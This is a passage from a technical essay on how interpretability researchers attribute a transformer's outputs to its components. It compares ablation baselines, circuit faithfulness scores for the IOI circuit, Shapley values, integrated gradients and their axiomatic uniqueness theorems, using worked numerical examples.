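One way to score a component is to replace its output with the output it produces on an unrelated prompt, then measure how much the model's output changes. A score of 1 means the replacement changed the model's output as much as switching the whole prompt would. By this measure, the first MLP block ranked first among GPT-2 Small's 24 attention and MLP blocks for recalling facts. It ranked 9th under zero ablation and 11th under direct logit attribution. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing that block's output with its output from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place in the model's predictions.

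This is spoofing, and Guo and colleagues used it to find out what the first MLP block transmits. The block's swap score was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and type of fact. It fell to 0.081 when both prompts asked for the same type of fact, such as someone's citizenship, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. The score for the attention block in layer 9 depended instead on the subject, falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared one. The first MLP block thus seems to carry the type of fact, and the attention block the subject. A method that minimises spoofing would not show this. Guo and colleagues compared swapping with zero ablation, not optimal ablation, so their results don't show that Li and Janson's measure ranks these components wrongly for its own purpose.

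A second difficulty is that the best constant might work by making the model do something it doesn't normally do. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used". They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the IOI task, which they tested, so the possibility is hard to dismiss there. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the model can perform well without a component, but the model may still depend on that component in ordinary use.

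The measure also has no sign, because it is a distance from the model's original predictions. A head that promotes the right name and a head that suppresses it both get positive scores. These scores can rank components, but adding them up doesn't explain a logit.

When the method is applied to whole circuits, the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so Li and Janson optimise all the constants together when they search for circuits. With 1,000 connections left intact in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, this gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation did, and 88% lower than resample ablation. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also came much closer to the best circuit of the same size, whose loss was only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits beat the hand-found one by 84–85%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability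 methods, instead computes each component's constant separately in advance. This takes less compute, but the proof no longer guarantees that the constants are the best ones when many components are missing at once.

Replacing the missing components with better constants, as optimal ablation does, doesn't always make a circuit match the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its right answers. Optimal ablation helped some circuits for completing Python documentation, but large gaps remained for IOI circuits. Spoofing by the missing components is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the IOI circuits fail.

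### How much the IOI circuit's score depends on the method

The standard test of a circuit's faithfulness is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test on the IOI circuit with several small changes. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference between the two names as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues got scores from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method.

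One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges, and the median was well over 100% when they also respected the token positions that the circuit specifies. They find this result worrying because that test best matches the published hypothesis. Ablating at all positions, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate, lowered the scores.

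The scores also depended on the replacement value. Replacing outputs with those from one random prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score kept rising as the average included more prompts (Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template). These results are consistent, because averaging over one prompt is the same as using that prompt's outputs, and adding prompts gradually removes the specific names that a single prompt would insert.

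The order of the calculation also changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures, presumably because the percentage becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it badly on many individual sentences.

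Another of their tests shows both deletion and spoofing. Pythia-2.8B has to name a well-known athlete's sport, choosing between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every component with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used activations from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those activations carried information about the wrong sport.

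They argue that such differences are more than measurement error, because the choice of ablation helps to define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer built by compiling a known program into weights, so we know exactly how it works. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them intact. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling but were scored against a circuit defined by zero ablation. All three got perfect scores when the reference circuit matched their ablation method.

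Miller and colleagues conclude, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." That seems right for constants such as token positions, where each ablation method correctly answers a different question. But once the question is settled, some measures of faithfulness may still be better than others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score could behave worse on new examples, so researchers who relied on the score could reject the better circuit.

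### The same debate about input features

Researchers who attribute predictions to a model's inputs have argued about baselines for longer than those who attribute them to its internal parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the issue as "Compared to what?" Common answers are an input of all zeros, the average input, random examples from the training data, or a baseline suited to the type of data, such as a blurred image.

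Sarpong and Commey illustrate the effect of the baseline with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Compared with $(0,0)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input half of the credit. Compared with $(1,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second input. The function and the prediction are the same in both cases, and the credits add up to the change in output each time, so the sum can't show which baseline is better. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that authors should state their baseline along with their scores.

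If two features always occur together, changing only one produces a combination that never appeared in training. One remedy is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given the other features. This gives the same result as ordinary random replacement only if the features are independent.

The remedy doesn't work well for components. Li and Janson note that the values inside a network nearly determine one another; for example, a neuron's activation can usually be worked out from the others in its layer. A replacement that was plausible given the other values would therefore be almost the same as the original, and every component would appear to have no effect. Almost any useful intervention on a component has to create an unusual combination of values, so a researcher can only check whether the later layers respond to it in a misleading way.

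### When a counterfactual baseline is a virtue

Dependence on a baseline is useful when the baseline is chosen to define a specific question, but it is a weakness when someone presents a score as a component's one true contribution. In the IOI task, the counterfactual prompts keep the sentence and change the names, so a head that matters under this comparison helps determine which name the model outputs. The comparison leaves out the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include that mechanism.

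The two-vector example has the same structure. When we ask why the logit was 0.8 rather than −0.8, the counterfactual effects are 1.6 for $b$ and 0 for $a$, which add up exactly to the difference. To explain why the logit was 0.8 rather than 1, we have to remove $a$, because comparing inputs on which $a$ is constant cannot show its effect.

Patching between paired prompts can leave out more than a researcher intends, because it preserves what the two prompts have in common. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with an average over many kinds of text, which removes much of that shared information too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation on the grounds that it gives much more complete circuits, but also lists objections to it, including that it can put the model in states it never normally reaches.

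The details of the pair may matter less when the question stays the same. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM-3, a protein language model, detects repeated stretches in a sequence. It searched for circuits using four ways of altering the sequence, including masking and shuffling, then tested each circuit under the other alterations. The choice of alteration affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. This result covers only one model and one fairly clear-cut behaviour, but other studies could also test circuits under alterations that were not used to find them.

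The main practical limit is finding matched pairs of prompts. Li and Janson point out that counterfactual prompts usually have to match the original word for word except in a few places, and that someone has to design new ones for each task. This is easy when the task involves two names in a sentence. For a broad behaviour, such as giving honest answers, there may be no matched prompt that changes only that behaviour.

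## Order and path: Shapley values and integrated gradients inside a transformer

The choice of baseline fixes the total that the scores should add up to, but not how to get from the baseline to the actual values. If researchers switch components on one at a time and credit each with the resulting change, a component's score can depend on which others are already on.

The product $f(x,y)=xy$ shows how credit can depend on the order in which variables change. Suppose $(x,y)$ moves from $(1,1)$ to $(3,2)$, so the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. If $x$ moves first, the output goes from 1 to 3 and then to 6, so $x$ gets 2 and $y$ gets 3. If $y$ moves first, the output goes from 1 to 2 and then to 6, so $y$ gets 1 and $x$ gets 4. Both orders give a total of 5. Moving $x$ alone adds 2 and moving $y$ alone adds 1. The other 2 is an interaction that appears only when both have moved, and each order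 credits it to the variable that moves last.

Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives $x$ a credit of 3 and $y$ a credit of 2. Integrated gradients moves both variables together in tiny steps along a straight line and credits each with the change that its movement causes. On that line, $x=1+2t$ and $y=1+t$. The slope of $f$ is $y$ with respect to $x$ and $x$ with respect to $y$, so $x$ gets $\int_0^1 (1+t)\cdot 2\,dt = 3$ and $y$ gets $\int_0^1 (1+2t)\,dt = 2$. The two methods agree here because both split the interaction in half.

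### The two definitions

Suppose there are $n$ components. For any set $T$ of them, let $v(T)$ be the model's output when the components in $T$ are on and the rest are at their baselines. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the components in $T$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in $v$ from turning on $i$, taken over all orders. In any single order, the changes add up to the difference between $v$ with everything on and $v$ with nothing on, so the averages add up to that difference too.

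The formula lets the researcher choose $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. In a transformer, this includes deciding what it means for a component to be "on". The values divide up direct effects if the component keeps its output from the original run, and total effects if it recomputes its output from what the earlier components now write.

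Integrated gradients comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). With $c$ for the actual outputs of all the components and $c'$ for their baselines, the credit of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (c_i-c_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{c_i} f\big(c'+\alpha(c-c')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients changes gradient times input in two ways. It uses the difference from the baseline instead of the input, and it averages the gradient over the whole line from the baseline instead of taking it only at the end. In practice, a program approximates this average by sampling gradients at evenly spaced points. The exact integrals sum to $f(c)-f(c')$. Shapley values and integrated gradients also satisfy further axioms, which single them out in uniqueness theorems.

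Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on $xy$ because it is linear in each variable separately. They differ on $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero, an example from *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026). Shapley values split the term $x_1x_2^2$ equally between the two variables, while integrated gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$ because $x_2$ is squared. Shapley values use only the outputs with each variable fully on or fully off, so they do not depend on the function's shape in between.

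### Scores for the two vectors

In the two-vector example, $a=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,4)$ add up to a stream of length 5, and the logit is the stream's second coordinate divided by its length. The baseline is zero. With neither vector present, the logit would be zero divided by zero, but real normalisation code adds a small constant under the square root, which makes it 0. The logit is also 0 with only $a$ present, 1 with only $b$, and 0.8 with both.

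| How the components come on | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ first | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $b$ first | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, constant of 0.00001 | −2.03 | 2.83 | 0.8 |

The Shapley values are easy to interpret. In half of the orderings, $a$ is added when there is nothing to shrink, and in the other half it shrinks the logit from 1 to 0.8. The integrated-gradients scores look like a bug, because $a$ gets −2.03 even though switching it on or off never changes the logit by more than 0.2.

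The calculation is correct, though. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the stream is $(3\alpha,4\alpha)$. Its direction is constant, so the logit hardly changes once the stream is much longer than the square root of the constant. By 1% of the stream's final length, the logit has already reached 0.798. The slopes do change, because normalisation keeps only the stream's direction, and a nudge of a given size turns a short vector much further than a long one. At 1% of full length, a sideways nudge moves the logit about a hundred times as much as it does at the end. In each small step, the score for $a$ therefore falls by $0.288\,d\alpha/\alpha$ and the score for $b$ rises by the same amount, where 0.288 is the live-scale gradient-times-input score at the end point. Over the last 99% of the line, these changes add up to about −1.33 for $a$ and +1.33 for $b$, while the logit rises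 by only 0.002.

Writing $\epsilon$ for the constant, the full integral is very nearly

$$\mathrm{IG}_a \approx -0.288\left(\ln\frac{10}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}-1\right), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b \approx 0.8-\mathrm{IG}_a .$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ the scores are −2.36 and 3.16, and with $10^{-12}$ they are −4.35 and 5.15. This change in $\epsilon$ alters the logit by less than a millionth. The scores add up to 0.8 every time, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

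Taking too few steps gives a different wrong answer. With 50 evenly spaced steps, ending at the full vectors, the scores are about −1.30 and +1.30 and sum to 0.001 instead of 0.8. Almost all of the rise in the logit happens before the first point evaluated, and from that point on the credits at each step nearly cancel. This is the relevance collapse that Ali and colleagues described and that *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) also proved for LayerNorm.

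The problem comes from using zero as the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the all-zero embedding as a baseline for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. That advice predates the first transformer by a few months, and it does not suit a network that divides by the length of its vectors. If the baseline for $b$ is instead its value on the opposite input, $(0,-4)$, and $a$ stays at $(3,0)$, the length of the stream never falls below 3. Both Shapley values and integrated gradients then assign 1.6 to $b$ and 0 to $a$.

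Shapley values avoid the blow-up here only because the example has so few components. Suppose we split $b$ into two heads that each write $(0,2)$. The stream is the same, but there are now six orders instead of two, and in some of them $a$ is added when only half of $b$ is present. This changes the score of $a$ from −0.1 to −0.215. As we split both components into more and more equal-sized pieces, a random order follows the straight line more closely, and the Shapley totals approach −2.03 for $a$ and 2.83 for $b$. Integrated gradients gives the same totals however we split the components, because each piece of a component has the same gradient and the pieces' scores add up.

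### What a different path can change

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, state the general result for path-based methods, which can use different baselines and different routes from them. Changing the baseline changes the total to be explained, while changing only the route redistributes the same total among the components. If the function is a sum of one-variable functions, every route gives the same scores. Credit can move only when components interact, meaning that the function's slope with respect to one component depends on the value of another.

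With two variables, the amount that moves has a simple geometric form. Compare two routes that share their end points, one of which runs above the other when $y$ is on the vertical axis. The difference in $x$'s credit is

$$\Phi_x^{\text{upper}}-\Phi_x^{\text{lower}} = \iint \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}\,dx\,dy ,$$

taken over the area between them. For $xy$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The routes "$y$ first" and "$x$ first" enclose a rectangle of area 2, which is the gap between 4 and 2. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half, so it gives 3.

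The same formula explains the strange score in the two-vector example. With the fraction of $a$ on the horizontal axis and the fraction of $b$ on the vertical axis, the mixed derivative is negative where $b$ is small relative to $a$ and positive elsewhere. The triangle above the straight line contributes +1.83 and the triangle below it −2.03. Comparing "$b$ first" with "$a$ first" adds these contributions, which leaves only −0.2. When an interaction has the same sign everywhere, as in $xy$, the scores from the two orders bound the score from any path on which neither fraction decreases. Normalisation breaks that condition, so the path can still matter when the gap between the two orders is small.

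Kavak and Wachinger also point out that a straight path gives no credit to a component with the same value at both ends. A curved path can give it credit, because the component's value can change along the way before returning to where it started.

### Why a shared scale makes components interact

In a transformer the plain-sum case almost never holds, even if the final normalisation is the only step that responds, because all the components share one divisor. Let $s_i$ be the frozen score of component $i$ and $q_i = r\cdot c_i/|r|^2$ its share of the squared length. If the sizes of components $i$ and $j$ vary, the mixed derivative of the logit (leaving out the constants) is

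$$3\,\mathrm{logit}\;q_iq_j-\mathrm{logit}\;\frac{c_i\cdot c_j}{|r|^2}-s_iq_j-s_jq_i .$$

For $a$ and $b$ this is $0.553-0-0-0.288=0.265$. In general the four terms cancel only by coincidence. A component that writes nothing towards the token's output direction still contributes to the length, so it interacts with every component that does write in that direction. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which form 12,090 pairs. Most of these interactions are probably small, but a rule for dividing credit has to account for all of them.

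Freezing the scale sets all of these mixed derivatives to zero. The logit becomes a plain sum, and with a baseline of zero every order and every path gives the direct logit attribution scores. This is an advantage, but it hides a choice of order. If the scale is treated as a separate item that moves from its baseline value to its final one, freezing it amounts to moving it first. There is nothing to divide at that point, so the scale gets no credit. If the scale moved last, $b$ would write its 4 into a stream that the model was still dividing by $\sqrt{0.00001}$. Then $b$ would get about 1,265 and the scale about −1,264, and before rounding these scores also add up to 0.8.

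Even with the final scale frozen, the interactions inside the network remain, so the total effects of components still depend on order.

### A path between two prompts

The most widely used path method for components follows a path between two prompts instead of starting from zero. It builds on edge attribution patching, which applies the gradient shortcut of attribution patching to connections between components. For the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching multiplies the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts by the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges, and edge attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass.

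A gradient taken at one end of the path can mislead even in the simplest case. When $(x,y)$ moves from $(1,1)$ to $(3,2)$, the product $xy$ rises by 5. Multiplying the gradient at $(3,2)$ by the change in each input credits $x$ with 4 and $y$ with 3, for a total of 7. Using the gradient at $(1,1)$ instead credits them with 2 and 1, for a total of 3. If the function is flat at the chosen end, a component can score zero even when changing it would change the output a lot.

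Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over a path. Writing $e$ and $e'$ for the token embeddings of the original and altered prompts, their score is

$$(c_u'-c_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_v$ the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. At each step the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, and all later activations follow from the blend. One benefit is that $L$ can be a distance from the model's own predictions. On the original prompt that distance is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so plain edge attribution patching has nothing to work with.

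Despite its name, this method only approximates integrated gradients for components. As the embeddings move along a straight line, the output of a component deep in the model moves along a curve, at an uneven rate. An exact calculation would multiply the gradient at each step by the component's movement during that step. The formula instead multiplies every gradient by the overall difference in the component's output, so the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the change in the model's output. They are acceptable for ranking edges, which is how Hanna and colleagues use them, but they can't reliably be read as shares of a total.

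They use only five steps, although standard integrated gradients needs 20 to 300. They suggest that the two prompts may lie close together, or that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits. Their own control supports the second explanation, since averaging just the two end gradients did about as well as the five-step path on five of the six tasks. For $xy$, that average gives exactly 3 and 2. The main benefit may therefore come from using the gradients at both ends, and the points between them may add little. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) still uses the method to find the parts of a model that its knowledge edits should target.

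Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, think the route does matter. For an edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line. They replaced the line with a path that follows the gradient, and the resulting IOI circuit in GPT-2 small kept 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for the straight line. The new method took nearly five times as long to run. But they multiply the average gradient by the straight-line difference, not by the movement along the new path, and their update rule doesn't ensure that the path reaches the altered prompt. The gain is therefore a reason to use the method for finding circuits, but it doesn't show that a bent path divides credit more correctly. Kavak and Wachinger changed the baseline and the path separately in image classifiers, and found that averaging over many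 baselines helped far more than redesigning the path.

### The cost of averaging over orders

Computing Shapley values requires no gradients but a great many runs. Earlier work could test all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, but the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have about $10^{47}$ combinations.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimates Shapley values by sampling. It studies image classifiers, including Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters (its equivalent of neurons). The method draws a random order, replaces filters with their average outputs one after another, and records each drop in accuracy. To reduce computation, it stops an order once the network has stopped functioning and counts the remaining filters as contributing nothing. It also spends further samples only on filters that might still belong among the top 100. On a smaller network, plain sampling took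 on the order of 100,000 samples, while sampling selectively took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same selective sampling.

Replacing the 10 highest-scoring filters in Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing 20 cut it to 8%. Replacing 20 random filters did not change it. The method found filters that the network depends on, though the experiment tests the ranking more than the individual values.

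The first shortcut also points to a difficulty with the definition of the Shapley value. In a random order, a component is equally likely to be in any position, so in about half of the orders, more than half of the model is still at its baseline when the component is switched on. A good part of every Shapley value therefore measures the component's effect in a badly damaged network. Skipping those cases saves time and arguably makes the result more relevant, but it is then no longer exactly the Shapley value.

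Other shortcuts have different drawbacks. KernelSHAP, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes, fits an additive model to sampled sets, mostly very small and very large ones, where a single member's effect is easiest to see. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only single heads and pairs, giving each head its own term plus half of every pairwise interaction. This would be exact for $xy$, at $2+\tfrac12\cdot 2=3$, but it ignores interactions among three or more heads. Its scores also don't directly show which heads produced an output, because the quantity it divides up is the entropy of the heads' attention choices.

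### Is layer order a natural path?

A transformer seems to have a built-in order, since each layer writes after the one before it. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this order for attribution. It takes the hidden states after a chosen list of layers, joins them with straight lines, and credits each segment to the layer where it ends. It integrates the gradient of the final readout, including the normalisation and the softmax, so the scores divide up a probability instead of a logit.

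They add up exactly, for a reason that has little to do with gradients. The integral of a gradient along any line is the difference between the function's values at the two ends. With $f$ for the readout and $h_j$ for the hidden state after the $j$-th chosen layer,

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = f(h_j)-f(h_{j-1}), \qquad \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = f(h_{\text{final}})-f(h_{\text{base}}).$$

The default version of IG-Lens computes no gradients. It scores each layer by the change in the logit lens's probability from one hidden state to the next. When the scores are added, every intermediate probability appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, so the sum would exactly equal the total change for any list of hidden states.

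The scores depend on which layers are on the list. Nguyen scored layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a question about the capital of Vietnam, and layer 12 got 0.959 of the probability of "capital". That figure covers everything that happened between the baseline (the average state over the sequence) and layer 12, so adding layer 6 would split it in two. Nguyen acknowledges this, and that the scores leave out whatever a layer contributes through the layers above it. Nguyen proposes testing whether ablating the layers where an answer first becomes readable does the most damage, but does not report the test.

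One argument for layer order is that each partial sum is a state the model passed through, whereas most Shapley orders create combinations it never produces. Later components also cannot affect earlier ones, so it makes some sense to credit a component given only what came before it.

Layer order is incomplete because it does not say which of the heads in a single layer comes first. The model also never applies its final readout to an intermediate state when it makes a prediction. And the scores depend on position, which is hard to defend in a measure of responsibility. If $a$ belongs to an earlier layer than $b$, the scores are 0 and 0.8. If the layers are reversed, they are −0.2 and 1. The two vectors, the final stream and the result of removing either component are the same in both cases. Layer order is a reasonable path for studying when an answer becomes readable, which is the question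 Nguyen asks, but it is not a neutral way to divide credit among the components that produced the answer.

Even within a single layer, credits can depend on how integrated gradients is applied. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) apply it to each layer of BERT in two ways: once across the whole layer, and once through the attention and MLP parts separately, multiplying the results. The normalised credits sum to 1 either way, but they need not match. Suzuki and colleagues looked for baselines that make the two methods agree and found that the attention baseline matters most. Agreement is a sensible check on the calculation, though both methods could produce the same misleading split.

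Another option is to report the interaction separately instead of dividing it. In the two-vector example, $a$ alone adds 0, $b$ alone adds 1 and having both subtracts 0.2, in either order. Baniecki and colleagues extend existing attribution methods in this way, splitting a feature's score into the part due to that feature alone and the parts that depend on each other feature. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ its own term plus a third of the interaction, and their method lists these two parts separately. With 156 components, a full table of pairwise interactions would have 12,090 entries, and larger groups can also interact.

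## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

Researchers often defend Shapley values and integrated gradients by citing theorems that each is the only method with certain desirable properties, or axioms. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* used axioms because experiments were hard to interpret. When a method did badly in a test, the fault could lie with the method, the model or the test's unnatural inputs.

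Shapley values come from game theory, where a game consists of a list of players and a function $v$ that assigns a payoff to every set of players. Here the players are components and the payoff is the model's output. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists the four axioms that researchers usually require. Integrated gradients has a close counterpart to each of these, as well as two additional axioms.

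| Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | In the two-vector example, −0.1 and 0.9 add up to 0.8 |
| Symmetry | Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable players get equal scores | When $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, each gets half of $x_1x_2$ |
| Null player | Sensitivity (b) | A player that never affects the output gets 0 | $x_2$ gets 0 if the output is $x_1^2$ |
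| Additivity | Linearity | Scores for a sum of outputs are sums of scores | A head's score for "Mary" minus "John" is its "Mary" score minus its "John" score |
| – | Sensitivity (a) | If changing one variable alone changes the output, its score is not 0 | $x$ gets credit when it goes from 0 to 2 and $1-\max(0,1-x)$ goes from 0 to 1 |
| – | Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | $2x$ and $x+x$ give $x$ the same score |

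Gradient times input fails sensitivity (a) in the table's example because the function's gradient at $x=2$ is 0. Some methods that pass credit back one layer at a time fail implementation invariance. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with $x_1x_2x_3$, where every variable goes from 0 to 1. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ and the method splits credit equally at each multiplication, $x_3$ gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_3$ gets 1/4.

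### Uniqueness for a fixed game

The proof that the Shapley value is unique starts with unanimity games. A unanimity game $U_T$ has value 1 if every member of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players, so they get 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is $1/|T|$. As *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) explains, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so additivity fixes the scores for all games.

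In the two-vector example with a live scale, the weights are 1 for $b$ alone and −0.2 for the pair:

$$v = U_{\{b\}} - 0.2\,U_{\{a,b\}} .$$

The first term gives $b$ a score of 1 and the second gives each component −0.1, so the totals are −0.1 for the other component and 0.9 for $b$. With a frozen scale, the game is $0.8\,U_{\{b\}}$, and its Shapley values are the direct logit attribution scores, 0 and 0.8. Each set of scores satisfies all four axioms for its own game.

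More generally, any list of scores is the Shapley value of some game, such as the one where the value of each set of players is the sum of its members' scores. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) examines whether attention weights are the Shapley values of some game. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no reason to prefer a set of scores until a researcher has justified the choice of game.

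Sundararajan and Najmi show that a variable the model ignores can get credit in one game and none in another. Suppose a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In nearly all of the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the output averages 2.5. One very rare data point has $x=y=5$ and an output of 25. To explain that output, one version of the Shapley value sets $v(T)$ to the average output over all data points that match the variables in $T$. Knowing either $x$ or $y$ is enough to identify the rare point, so each gets half of the difference between 25 and 2.5. A second version replaces the missing variables with baseline values, and $x$ gets 0. The null-player axiom holds in both games, because $x$ is not a null player in the first game even though the model never uses it.

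The uniqueness theorem settles how to divide credit once someone has justified a game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that this variety makes it meaningless. They prefer the second version because the baseline can be chosen to suit the question. For a rejected loan applicant, for example, the baseline can keep the applicant's actual age, so that only things the applicant could change receive credit.

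The list of players is also a choice. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats the query, key and value inputs of an attention head as three players, each carrying information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. It then computes their Shapley values from the eight possible combinations. This is better grounded than giving each input a third of the credit, as the UNPACK algorithm does, but the theorem doesn't justify choosing those three players.

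### Corrections for integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gave a two-step argument for the uniqueness of integrated gradients, and both steps turned out to need correction. It first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

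Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found the gap in the second step. Symmetry preservation applies only to variables that start at the same value and end at the same value. When the values differ, the route can bend. For $xy$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$, their counterexample gives the route $x=t^2$, $y=t^2+t$. The straight line credits each variable with 1, while the bent route credits them with

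$$\int_0^1 (t^2+t)\,2t\,dt=\tfrac{7}{6} \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 t^2\,(2t+1)\,dt=\tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Lerma and Lucas admit that their route is artificial, and they still recommend the straight line because it is the simplest.

The first step relied on a theorem about sharing costs. In cost-sharing problems, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attribution methods must allow negative scores. Once negative scores are allowed, methods using routes on which a variable overshoots and comes back also satisfy the axioms, though the theorem was supposed to exclude them. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when moving variables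 from their baselines towards their actual values never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy the longer list, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, are averages over routes that never backtrack.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved corrected uniqueness theorems in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. In one of them, integrated gradients is the only method that uses a single non-backtracking route, preserves symmetry, and does not depend on units, so measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius does not change the attributions. This excludes Lerma and Lucas's route, which bends by an amount that depends on the numerical gap between $x$ and $y$.

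Even the corrected theorems leave a choice between axioms. If the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives each variable credit in proportion to its value. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, it gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split slightly more principled. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between those two results "somewhat subjective".

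The repair also doesn't suit components very well. When the model's input moves along a straight line, a neuron's activation $h_j$ may rise and then fall. Its exact credit, called conductance, follows that movement:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt ,$$

where $G$ is the rest of the network. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a path method whose path can backtrack, which suggests to them that such paths are useful. The axiom that rescues uniqueness for inputs would thus exclude a natural way to score neurons.

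### Whether additivity suits explanation

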